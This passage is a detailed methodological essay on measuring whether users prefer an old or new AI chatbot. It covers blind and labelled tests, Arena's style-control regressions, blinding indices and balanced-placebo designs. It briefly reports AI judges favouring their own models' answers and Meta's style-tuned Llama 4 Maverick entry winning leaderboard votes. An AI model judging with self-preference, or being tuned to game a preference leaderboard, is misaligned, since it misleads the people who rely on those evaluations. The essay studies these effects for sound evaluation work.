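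Complaints also can't show how many people noticed nothing, or how many suspected a switch that had not happened. That October, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* guessed that GPT-5 was secretly writing GPT-4o's replies. The user may have been right, or may have mistaken ordinary variation in GPT-4o's replies for a switch. OpenAI could investigate this by comparing complaint rates after messages it had sent to a different model and after similar messages it had not.

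There is better evidence that people can learn to recognise a human author's style. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and had it answer questions in his place. Participants saw Dennett's own answer beside four of the model's and tried to pick out his. Experts on his work succeeded about half the time, while ordinary participants did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

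Familiarity therefore seems to help. But the experts knew Dennett's arguments as well as his prose, and could rule out answers that expressed views he would never have held. A chatbot has no comparable set of views. On the other hand, the imitations came from a model trained to sound like Dennett, while a developer may not have tried to make a new model sound like the old one.

No published study appears to have given chatbot users a pair of unlabelled answers and asked which came from their usual model. Morabito and colleagues came fairly close by using misleading descriptions, but they did not ask anyone to guess which model they were really using.

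### Why a pair is easier than a single answer

The Dennett experts chose from five answers, whereas a rater in a blind comparison sees only two. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of how people tell similar things apart, allows comparison of these tasks.

Suppose every answer feels familiar to the rater to some degree. This familiarity varies from answer to answer along a bell curve, and its average is higher for the rater's usual model than for others. Let *d′* ("d prime") be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

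With a single answer, the rater's best strategy is to say "that's my usual model" when the feeling is stronger than the midpoint between the averages. If half of the answers come from the usual model, the probability of being right is

Φ(*d′* / 2)

With a pair, the rater can simply choose the answer that feels more familiar. The difference between the two feelings has an average of *d′* and, if they vary independently, a standard deviation of √2. The probability of being right is then

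Φ(*d′* / √2)

A rater with a *d′* of 1 would be right about 69% of the time when judging a single answer and 76% when choosing from a pair. The Dennett experts' score corresponds to a *d′* of about 1, so people with the same ability could pick the right answer from a pair about three quarters of the time.

Seeing a pair of answers may help raters more in practice because both answers respond to the same prompt. A question about tax will make almost any model sound dry. A rater who sees one dry answer may wrongly conclude that it didn't come from their usual, cheerful model, but a rater who sees two can still choose the more cheerful one. If the familiarity a rater feels with one answer has a correlation of 0.5 with the familiarity they feel with the other, the 76% rises to 84%.

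Naming the model behind a single text is harder than either task because the rater has to consider every model they know. AI models did poorly at this in the study by Desai and colleagues, but such results don't show that raters can't recognise their usual model in a blind pair.

More people choose correctly than recognise their usual model, because those who guess are right half the time. If 30% recognise it and the other 70% guess, 65% will choose correctly (the 30% plus half of the 70%).

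### What recognition could do to the result

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the successor's answer when they recognise neither model, but only 35% do when they recognise them. If 30% of raters recognise the models, the successor's share in the blind test is

(0.70 × 55%) + (0.30 × 35%) = 49%

The successor has a ten-point lead among people who judge the text without knowing its source, but trails by 30 points among the rest. The developer would conclude from the overall result that people like the two models about equally. With these preferences, the successor would fall behind if more than a quarter of raters recognised the models.

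Recognition would also make the label effect look smaller than it is. If, once the names were visible, everyone voted like the people who had already recognised the models, the successor's share would fall from 49% in the blind comparison to 35% in the labelled one. The developer would measure an effect of 14 points, even though the names lowered the successor's share by 20 points among people who hadn't recognised the models. More generally, if a proportion *r* of raters already recognise the models, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − *r*).

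People can also misidentify the models. Suppose 10% of raters mistake the successor's answer for the incumbent's and, out of loyalty to the incumbent, choose that answer 65% of the time. Another 20% recognise the models correctly and choose the successor's answer 35% of the time, while the remaining 70% choose it 55% of the time. The successor's overall share is 52%, which hides part of the loyalty to the incumbent because the mistaken raters' loyal votes count for the successor.

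All these examples depend on the assumption that recognition changes people's votes. But people who recognise the incumbent have probably used it most, perhaps because they like the way it writes. They might choose the successor only 35% of the time even if they didn't know which model was which. The 49% would then be an accurate average of people's preferences.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that recognition affects ratings much. Its participants, who included therapists, could distinguish therapists' answers from AI answers well above chance, but those who could tell them apart did not rate the answers significantly differently from those who couldn't. However, the study compared humans with AI rather than a model participants used every day with its replacement, so loyalty to a particular model could not have affected their ratings.

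The AI judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* were biased towards their own models' answers, and showing the names barely changed this bias. The judges may have been responding to a familiar style rather than recognising a model.

### Measuring how many raters see through the test

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because side effects can reveal to patients that they are taking the real drug. Researchers often ask participants to guess which treatment they received, and use the guesses to calculate a blinding index. One common version is

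(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants

People who answer "don't know" count only in the total. Random guessing would produce an index of 0. An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly.

A developer could apply the index to AI models by showing 200 long-standing users a blind pair of answers and asking which came from the model they normally use. If 90 are right, 50 are wrong and 60 don't know, the index is (90 − 50) / 200 = 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.11. If the people who are only guessing are right as often as they are wrong, their guesses cancel out, and the index estimates the proportion who recognised the incumbent, here 20%. The developer could use this as *r* in the calculations above.

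A drug trial usually reports the index separately for patients on the drug and patients on the placebo. In a blind comparison every rater sees both models, so separating regular users of the old model from everyone else is more useful. If 100 regular users have an index of 0.60 and 300 newcomers have an index of 0, the combined index is 0.15. A developer that saw only the combined index could miss how many of its regular users had recognised the model.

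Guesses can also depend on when people are asked. Patients who feel better often guess that they received the real drug, so a high index may mean that the drug worked rather than that the blinding failed. Raters who guess after voting can reason the same way, so someone who is fond of GPT-4o may assume that the answer they liked was GPT-4o's.

Raters who assume that the answer they prefer came from their usual model could produce a high index even if nobody recognised anything. Suppose all raters make this assumption and 60% prefer the incumbent's answer. Then 60% guess correctly and 40% wrongly, for an index of 0.20. If 60% had preferred the successor's answer instead, the index would be −0.20. In both cases, the index would measure only which answer raters preferred.

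Asking for the guess before the vote avoids this inference, but it encourages raters to think about the models' identities while judging the answers. The developer could instead randomly assign raters to two groups, one that only votes and one that only guesses. The guessers will look for clues that voters might ignore, so the index calculated from their guesses probably overstates how many voters recognised the incumbent. They may also still assume that the better answer came from the model they like.

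## Is style a clue to identity or part of what people choose?

If regular users recognise the incumbent by its style, a developer could try to prevent this by making both models write in the same tone and layout, or adjust the votes afterwards to account for the differences. People disagree about whether it should, because tone and layout are also part of what users receive.

Those who would remove style argue that a rater who recognises the old model by its usual emojis is no longer judging blind, and that style can win votes without better content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts judge answers that contained deliberate flaws. They rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If people judge old and new models the same way, a fluent wrong answer can beat a terse correct one. Style is also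 easier to change than knowledge, so it would be a mistake to keep an old model only because its replacement uses too many bullet points, if one line of instructions would stop it.

The other side replies that tone and layout are part of what users get. Someone cooking from a phone wants numbered steps, and someone writing about a bereavement wants a kind reply. A developer that removes tone and layout from a comparison learns which product people would prefer in a form that the developer doesn't sell. Style can also be hard to change. OpenAI tried to give its later models GPT-4o's warmth, and some users still found them cold.

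Both sides need to separate style from content, but there is no agreed way to do it. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS accepts that choosing which features to adjust for is partly a matter of interpretation, and suggests that words associated with refusals could count as a style feature. But a model that refuses to answer a medical question also withholds information from the user, however politely it refuses.

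### Telling both models to write plainly

The simplest remedy changes the answers before anyone judges them:

1. The developer writes one instruction, such as "Answer in at most 80 words of plain prose, without headings, lists, bold type or emojis."
2. It gives both models this instruction together with the same prompts from users.
3. It checks the answers and drops any pair in which a model broke the rules.
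4. Raters compare the remaining pairs without seeing the names.

The public voting site for GPT-4o and GPT-5 used an instruction of this kind.

A word limit changes what a model says as well as how it says it. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. In 250 words, a model can explain that ibuprofen may raise blood pressure, name the tablets that make the combination riskier and suggest an alternative. In 80 words, it has to leave some of this out. If the incumbent's strength was thoroughness, the developer has treated that strength as style and removed it from the test. Layout can carry content too, since a reader can compare three phone contracts more easily in a table than in a paragraph.

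Brevity can even make an answer wrong, because some models work through a problem in the answer itself and a short limit leaves no room for that. LMSYS gives such step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that may make an answer both longer and better. A limit would do less harm to a model that reasons in a separate stage before it answers. The instruction could therefore favour a successor that reasons separately over an incumbent that doesn't, even if users would never impose such a limit.

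If one model often exceeds the limit on complicated questions, dropping those pairs in step 3 leaves mostly questions that suit short answers. The instruction also doesn't make the models anonymous, because software could still identify models about nine times in ten after researchers had asked for plain text.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI connected to them directly, so users saw plainer text than other models produced. Scale AI considered giving models a formatting instruction but decided against it, and both models tended to rank lower. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. This example supports removing the effect of style from rankings, because a company building a product on o3 could have asked it to use headings and lists.

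### How style control adjusts the votes

Arena leaves the answers as they are and adjusts the scores instead. Style control, which LMSYS introduced in August 2024, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for preferring model A to model B:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ (gamma) is a coefficient that gives the effect of that difference on the vote. To calculate *z* for length, LMSYS first takes

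(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalises the result so that the features are comparable. If this is done in the usual way, one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences typically vary.

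The fitting procedure estimates the models' scores and the coefficients together. It can separate them because the length gap between the same two models varies from prompt to prompt. If models win more often on prompts where they write more than their opponents, the length coefficient goes up. Any advantage a model still has at equal length raises its score.

LMSYS published its first coefficients in August 2024. The organisation behind Arena, by then called LMArena, published new ones in April 2025 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after adding emojis and tone to the regression.

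| Feature | All four features, August 2024 | Formatting only, August 2024 | Emojis and tone added, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length matters far more than other style features. Between two evenly matched models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the votes. An answer of the same length with one standard deviation more lists would win less than 51%.

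Formatting has a larger coefficient when the regression leaves out length. Longer answers usually contain more lists and headings, so the formatting coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Because the coefficient depends on which other features the analyst included, it doesn't measure a fixed human taste for lists.

The adjustment can reverse the order of an old and a new model. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, ranked sixth in the unadjusted figures, five places above a version of GPT-4 Turbo from that April. With style control, it ranked 11th, two places below the GPT-4 Turbo version. Scale AI's method is similar but also adjusts for loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place before the adjustments, which moved it to fourth and GPT-5 Chat to first. The loading-time adjustment is debatable because waiting is part of the user's experience.

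Arena still extends the Bradley-Terry model in this way. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the style coefficients were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. In December 2025, LMArena released the code behind its rankings, including the extension for style. But in August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for its search ranking, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

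### A lead that depends on length

Suppose that a successor wins 56% of the votes against the incumbent and that its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length coefficient is 0.25, and the answers don't differ in formatting. (These figures are invented, though the coefficient is close to Arena's.)

The log-odds of preferring the successor are

ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.241

Subtracting the effect of length gives 0.241 − 0.25 = −0.009. Converting this back to a share gives

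1 / (1 + *e*^0.009) ≈ 49.8%

The 49.8% estimate predicts that people would like the two models about equally if their answers were the same length, but nobody voted on such answers. It also assumes that the whole coefficient reflects a preference for length itself. If half of it came from useful content in the longer answers, the developer should subtract only 0.125, and the successor's share would be about 52.9%.

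The votes can't show which figure is right. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and it planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly. Until someone runs such a trial on these two models, the developer should treat the adjusted share as a sign of how much the result could depend on length.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an experimental version of the model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Days after the launch, on April 8, 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) quotes both Meta's announcement and Arena's statement.

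Meta had partly disclosed the difference. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise, noted that Meta called the entry experimental and described it as optimised for conversation. Meta told reporters that it tried out many versions of its models, but the version people could download was different from the entry.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version wrote more plainly. In Arena's tests, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI News reported.

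LMArena extended style control to cover this kind of writing later that month. An AI model sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. One "very positive" example began by calling a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful" and added a dog emoji. When LMArena adjusted for length, formatting, emojis and tone, experimental Maverick dropped in the rankings.

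Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time in LMArena's data. That figure is unadjusted, so part of the gap may exist because stronger models also sound more cheerful. In the regression, a more positive tone still had a small advantage, while the coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.004). Maverick's length and enthusiasm are therefore more likely to have won it votes than its emojis, although the coefficients are averages over many models and voters.

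People who want to remove style can fairly cite Maverick, whose crowd-pleasing manner won votes even though its name was hidden. But the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because Meta's customisation may also have changed the content of the answers.

The case also supports the other side's main principle, that a test should use the product people will receive. Voters preferred the experimental model's answers, but Meta released a different model to the public. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers that want a public score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release.

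### One average taste for all raters

Few voters could have preferred experimental Maverick out of habit, because the public had not been using it. Regular users of an incumbent model, however, may like its style because they know it, and style control was not built to detect this effect of familiarity.

The features that affect votes may differ from those that identify a model. Length has the largest effect on votes, yet a program that counted only words could not tell two versions of Claude Sonnet apart. Emojis have almost no average effect on votes, but a regular user may recognise the incumbent from a single one.

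An average effect of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Imagine a test in which 20% of raters normally use the incumbent, whose answers contain one standard deviation more emojis than the successor's. The models are otherwise evenly matched. For the regular users, the emojis add 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the incumbent, and for everyone else they subtract 0.125. The incumbent then wins 62.2% of the regular users' votes and 46.9% of the others', so its overall share is

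(0.20 × 62.2%) + (0.80 × 46.9%) ≈ 50%

The average effect of the emojis is (0.20 × 0.5) − (0.80 × 0.125) = 0, so style control would estimate a coefficient of about zero and leave the result at 50%. Votes that regular users cast out of habit would still count in full. If the developer reran the test with regular users as half of the raters, the incumbent would win about 54.6% of the votes, although neither model had changed.

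To find the difference, the developer needs a term that combines style with the rater's usual model. Let *a* now be the incumbent's score, *b* the successor's and *z* the difference in emojis. Let *u* be 1 for a rater who normally uses the incumbent and 0 for anyone else. The log-odds of preferring the incumbent are then

*a* − *b* + γ*z* + η*u* + δ(*z* × *u*)

Here γ is the effect of emojis on people who don't normally use the incumbent, η (eta) is any preference for the incumbent that its regular users have regardless of emojis, and δ (delta) is the additional effect of emojis on those regular users. In the example, γ is −0.125, η is 0 and δ is 0.625. Setting δ to zero estimates the result if regular users reacted to emojis like everyone else. The incumbent's share then falls to 46.9%, which puts the successor ahead, unlike in the original average.

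The regression can estimate η and δ separately only if the difference in emoji count between the two models varies across pairs. If the incumbent used, say, three more emojis than the successor in every pair, a general loyalty to the incumbent and a liking for its emojis would produce the same choices.

Arena and Scale AI partly address this by including terms for the organisation or model behind the earlier replies in a chat. Each term, like η*u*, shifts the odds by a fixed amount regardless of style. Neither accounts for the model that someone has used for the past year.

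The developer would have to find out which model each rater usually uses from account records or by asking them. LMArena's description of the 140,000 conversations it released in 2025 lists the text, the vote and counts of formatting features among the main fields, but not the voter's usual model.

Even a large δ would not prove that people recognised the incumbent. They may have become regular users because they already liked emojis, and removing the effect would then remove a real preference. The developer would need separate evidence of recognition, such as raters' guesses about which model wrote each answer.

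### Choosing a remedy

A developer that wants to know which model people will like better in its product should keep each model's native style and not adjust the votes for it, because style is part of the product. The developer should still check accuracy separately.

Style control is more useful for finding out why a model won. If the successor's share falls from 56% to 50% after the adjustment, the developer should read the longer answers to see whether the extra text is helpful or padding. Unlike a plain-style instruction, this method doesn't change what either model wrote, but it needs a lot of votes. A test with 850 votes, like Surge AI's, could estimate the length coefficient only to within about 0.13, even if length varied as much as it does on Arena. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone would put the adjusted share anywhere from about 46% to 53%. Using Arena's coefficient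 instead would look more precise, but it might not apply, because the search ranking shows that people's taste for a style can depend on what they are doing.

Testing models with plain-style instructions is realistic when the product will use the same instructions. A voice assistant can't convey bold text, for example, and a service that replies by text message has to be brief. For a general chatbot, the result shows only which model performs better under that restriction.

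Neither remedy is enough for a developer that suspects its regular users are voting for the incumbent out of habit. The developer needs to know which model each rater normally uses and to estimate the effect of style separately for the incumbent's users.

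## How to separate the name, the style and the answer

A developer can estimate the effects of the name, the style and the answer in one experiment. The developer has to vary the names and the style independently and know which model each rater normally uses.

### The design

1. The developer gives both models the same prompts and collects two answers from each, one in its native style and one under a plain-style instruction. It then fixes these answers, so that all raters of a given style read the same texts.
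2. It recruits regular users of the incumbent, regular users of the successor, and people who use neither. The second group exists only once some people have had the successor for a while, so a gradual release is a good time to run the test.
3. Within each group, it randomly assigns raters to no labels, true labels or swapped labels, and to native or plain style.
4. Each rater judges about ten pairs, in random order and with the answers in random positions.

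Statisticians call this a factorial design, because it combines every kind of labelling with every style. It has six arms, and each contains all three groups of users.

Each rater should see only one kind of labelling, since someone who saw a mixture might work out that some labels were false. Haverals and Martin (2025) took this precaution in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, where 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. Each person saw only five of the 30 pairs, but every pair appeared under all three kinds of labelling.

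The use of false labels comes from medical research. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes the balanced placebo design, in which researchers give half the participants a drug and half a placebo, then tell half of each group the truth and the other half the opposite. This separates the effect of what people receive from the effect of what they are told. In a comparison of AI models, the answers replace the drug and placebo, and the model names replace what participants are told they received.

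### Calculating the label effect

Code true labels as *x* = +1, swapped labels as *x* = −1 and no labels as *x* = 0. If *p* is the successor's preference share, the model is

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = θ + λ*x*

Here θ (theta) is the preference for the successor's answers and λ (lambda) is the label effect, both in log-odds. A positive λ means the names help the successor. Adding the equations for the two labelled arms removes λ, so θ is the average of the two log-odds. Subtracting the equations removes θ, so λ is half the difference between the log-odds.

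Suppose raters choose the successor's answers 40% of the time under true labels and 58% under swapped labels. The log-odds are

ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41 and ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

- label effect: (−0.41 − 0.32) / 2 ≈ −0.36
- preference for the answers: (−0.41 + 0.32) / 2 ≈ −0.04

An answer preference of −0.04 converts to a share of 49%, which is close to a tie. Showing the true names lowers that share to 40%, so a developer that ran only the labelled comparison would see a clear loss.

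### What the unlabelled arm checks

Two labelled arms always produce values for θ and λ, even if the model is wrong. The unlabelled arm provides a check, because the model predicts its result (49% in the example). With 1,570 independent votes in each arm, chance could put the observed share up to about three points from the prediction.

If the unlabelled share were 56%, the model would have failed, perhaps because any label makes people read less closely, or because a name helps one model's answers more than the other's.

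Drug trials show that such interactions can happen. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, gave 480 volunteers either hydroxyzine, a drug that causes drowsiness, or a placebo. Some were told, truly or falsely, which they were taking, and others were not told. The separate effects of taking the drug and of being told they were taking it added up to 99 units on the trial's drowsiness scale, but taking the drug under its true name produced 140. In an earlier trial with caffeine, Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (2010), in *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, found the opposite. The separate effects on people's energy added up to 37 units, but caffeine under its true name produced only 30.

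Two experiments that compared human and AI writing provide real votes for trying the check. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), raters judged rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts, with 1,800 votes per arm for each task. The predictions below come from applying the formula to the published shares.

| Share choosing the AI text | True labels | Swapped labels | Predicted without labels | Observed without labels |
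|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary passages (Haverals and Martin) | 47.8% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 35.2% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 39.2% | 76.5% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 36.3% | 68.4% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

The prediction is good for three of the tasks but is off by about four points for the summaries, which is more than chance would usually produce.

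The procedure may explain the miss. Zhu and colleagues asked raters in the unlabelled arm to guess which text a human had written before they chose the better one. For the summaries, 56.9% of the guesses were right, compared with about half for the other tasks. If raters treated their own guesses as labels, the AI summaries' share should have been

(0.569 × 39.2%) + (0.431 × 76.5%) ≈ 55.3%

This is almost exactly the observed 55.0%. The match doesn't prove that the guesses caused the miss, but it is a good reason not to ask for a guess before the vote.

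### Comparing groups of users

The developer should calculate both numbers separately for each group. Suppose the results in native style are as follows:

| Raters' usual model | Successor's share, true labels | Successor's share, swapped labels | Label effect | Preference for the successor's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 32% | 62% | −0.62 | −0.13 |
| Successor | 58% | 46% | +0.24 | +0.08 |
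| Neither | 52% | 50% | +0.04 | +0.04 |

*The figures are invented.*

In this example, each group of regular users favours the name it knows, while newcomers hardly react to either. This suggests that experience with a model matters more than its public reputation. If all three groups had a label effect of about −0.4, a bad reputation for the successor would be a better explanation.

A larger label effect among the incumbent's users would show that the names influence them more than other people, but not why. The cause could be trust, resentment or a distrust of new products that had already kept them with the incumbent.

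The plain-style arms help explain why users prefer a model's answers. Suppose the incumbent's users favour its answers in its native style but not in plain style. If newcomers' preferences are the same in both styles, the incumbent's users probably like its familiar style. If newcomers' preferences change just as much, the plain-style instruction may have made the incumbent's answers worse.

Some prompts should have answers that raters can check, because names may matter less there. One of Haverals and Martin's literary exercises banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. When the label credited that version to a human, its share fell from 12 of 31 votes to 6 of 33. Chance could explain the drop, but there is no sign that the human label helped.

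### How many votes the experiment needs

To detect a five-point difference between two arms when both shares are near 50%, the developer needs about

(1.960 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

independent votes per arm. The 1.960 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.842 gives the experiment 80% power, which means it would detect a real five-point difference four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote near 50%, and the 2 is there because both arms contribute random error.

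Swapping the labels reduces the number of votes needed to measure a label effect. If true names lower the successor's share by five points, swapped names should raise it by about five. The two arms then differ by about ten points, and about 390 votes in each are enough to detect the difference. The developer still needs the larger number of votes to measure the successor's share in the unlabelled arm to within a few points.

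Comparing groups takes more votes, because each group's label effect has its own random error. To detect a five-point difference between the label effects of incumbent users and newcomers, the developer needs each group to cast about 785 votes under true labels and another 785 under swapped labels.

These figures assume that every vote is independent, but one rater's votes tend to resemble each other. If each rater votes *m* times and any two of their votes have a correlation of *r*, the developer should multiply the number of votes by

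1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If each rater casts ten votes and the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.1, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1.9, from 1,570 to about 2,980, which roughly 300 people could supply. The analysis also has to allow for repeated votes. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) did this for 10,920 judgments from 544 readers by clustering standard errors by reader, which avoids treating one person's votes as independent.

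Recruiting more raters can't make up for a narrow set of prompts. If the developer uses only 20 pairs of answers, it may get a precise result about those pairs and still know little about the two models.

### When raters don't believe the label

A regular user may see the old model's usual emojis under the new model's name and conclude that the label is wrong. Alcohol researchers have had the same problem. In *An Evaluation of the Balanced Placebo Design in Alcohol Administration Research*, 44% of the people who received alcohol but were told their drink had none reported drinking some. Only 6% of those who were told their tonic water contained alcohol realized it didn't. Lyvers and Maltzman, in *The balanced placebo design*, likewise found that the alcohol itself overrode what they had told people about their drinks.

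Disbelief affects both of the experiment's estimates. In the worked example, suppose a third of raters under swapped labels recognise the answers and vote as they would under true labels. The successor's share in that arm falls from 58% to

(2/3 × 58%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 52%

The label effect shrinks from −0.36 to −0.24, and the estimated preference for the successor's answers falls from 49% to 46%.

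The unlabelled arm may not reveal the error. If a third of its raters also recognise the answers and vote as if they had seen the names, its share falls to 46% too, and the check passes even though both figures are wrong.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence of whether users recognise the models, such as the blinding index. It can also compare the label effects in the two styles. If labels affect incumbent users much more in plain style than in native style, those users may be rejecting false labels when they can recognise the writing. But plain style doesn't fully hide which model wrote an answer.

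A cover story can make false labels more believable. *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design* describes an experiment that tried this with alcohol, for instance by attributing the signs of drunkenness to a sham second drug. A developer could tell raters that both models had recently changed their writing style, but that would be another lie and could change how raters judge the style.

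### When to ask which model raters think they saw

Raters should answer this question after their last vote but before the developer tells them the purpose of the experiment. If they answer after the first pair, they may start looking for false labels in the rest. If they already know that some labels were false, they may claim doubts they didn't have at the time. Enck and colleagues warn that questions about belief can produce biased answers even when researchers ask them after the test.

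It helps to ask raters what the labels were and, separately, whether they ever doubted them. A rater who can't remember the labels wasn't paying attention to them, while one who remembers them but didn't believe them may have recognised the writing. Participants in the hydroxyzine trial were given either true or false descriptions. Of those asked about the descriptions, 91% said they had believed them when they took the capsule, but only about 80% said they had believed them throughout.

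The developer should keep the doubters in the main analysis. They are probably the people who know the incumbent best, so removing them would make the swapped-label group less experienced than the true-label group.

### The ethics of false labels

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) distinguishes between withholding information and lying. Participants in an ordinary drug trial know that they may receive a placebo, but a researcher who tells them a placebo is a drug is lying. Similarly, a blind comparison withholds the models' names, while a swapped-label comparison gives participants false ones.

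The American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers must also explain the deception as soon as they can and let participants withdraw their data. A developer should therefore first consider using only the unlabelled and true-label arms, which can estimate both numbers without deception. The developer would need about four times as many votes per arm to measure the label effect with the same precision, and couldn't tell whether the particular names or the presence of labels had caused it.

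Zhu and colleagues defend their false labels by saying that the deception was brief and exposed nobody to harm. Miller and colleagues think explaining a lie afterwards doesn't make it right, because people never had the chance to refuse to join a deceptive study. They recommend "authorized deception", which means telling people, before they consent, that researchers have misdescribed some aspects of the study.

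This warning might make raters suspicious of the labels. Enck and colleagues cite a pain experiment in which authorized deception did not spoil the data, but those participants were not trying to identify a chatbot they used every day. The developer should give the same warning in every arm so that any suspicion it causes isn't limited to one.

Miller and colleagues consider deception especially troubling when doctors use it on their own patients. A developer that lies to its own customers has a similar problem, so it should recruit volunteers outside the app and avoid prompts about medicine or money. It should also show every pair again with the correct names at the end of the session. The researchers in the hydroxyzine trial contacted people after the study had finished and reached only 56% of them.

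### Following people for several weeks

To find out whether the effect of a name outlasts a single session, the developer could run a crossover trial, in which each person uses both models in turn:

- **Names:** Half the participants see the models' real names throughout. The others see "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Nobody sees a false name.
- **Order:** Each person uses one model for four weeks and the other for the next four, in random order. The developer doesn't update either model during the trial.
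- **Ratings:** Participants rate the model they are using every week.
- **Final choice:** Participants choose one model to keep for the following month, knowing that they will lose access to the other.

The final choice resembles adoption more closely than a vote on two answers does, because people have to live with the result. It also avoids the mistake in the New Coke tests, where tasters reportedly didn't know that one drink would be discontinued.

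Crossover trials need fewer people because they compare each person's ratings of both models. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs a quarter as many participants as one in which each person uses a single model.

The weakness is carryover, which occurs when the first treatment still affects people during the second. In the caffeine trial, Hammami and colleagues left 48 hours between the two periods so that the drug could clear from people's bodies. A break would not make people forget how to write prompts for GPT-4o, and regular users of the incumbent already have those habits when the trial starts. The developer can compare the two orders and analyse the first four weeks alone, when newcomers have used only one of the models.

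A small control group could use the same model for all eight weeks, first as "Assistant A" and then as "Assistant B". The researchers wouldn't have to lie, because the consent form would tell all participants who don't see the models' real names that the two assistants might be the same model. If the control group preferred the second assistant, the preference would have to come from the order, the new name or chance.

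The weekly ratings would show whether the effect of the names lasts. Suppose people who see the successor's name rate it half a point lower in the first week than people who use it as "Assistant A". If the gap has disappeared by the fourth week, the name mattered mainly at launch. If the gap remains, the developer has evidence of a more lasting dislike, as long as it also counts the people who dropped out. But the gap could also shrink because people who aren't shown the name gradually work out which model they are using, so the developer should ask them which model they think it is at the end of each four-week period.
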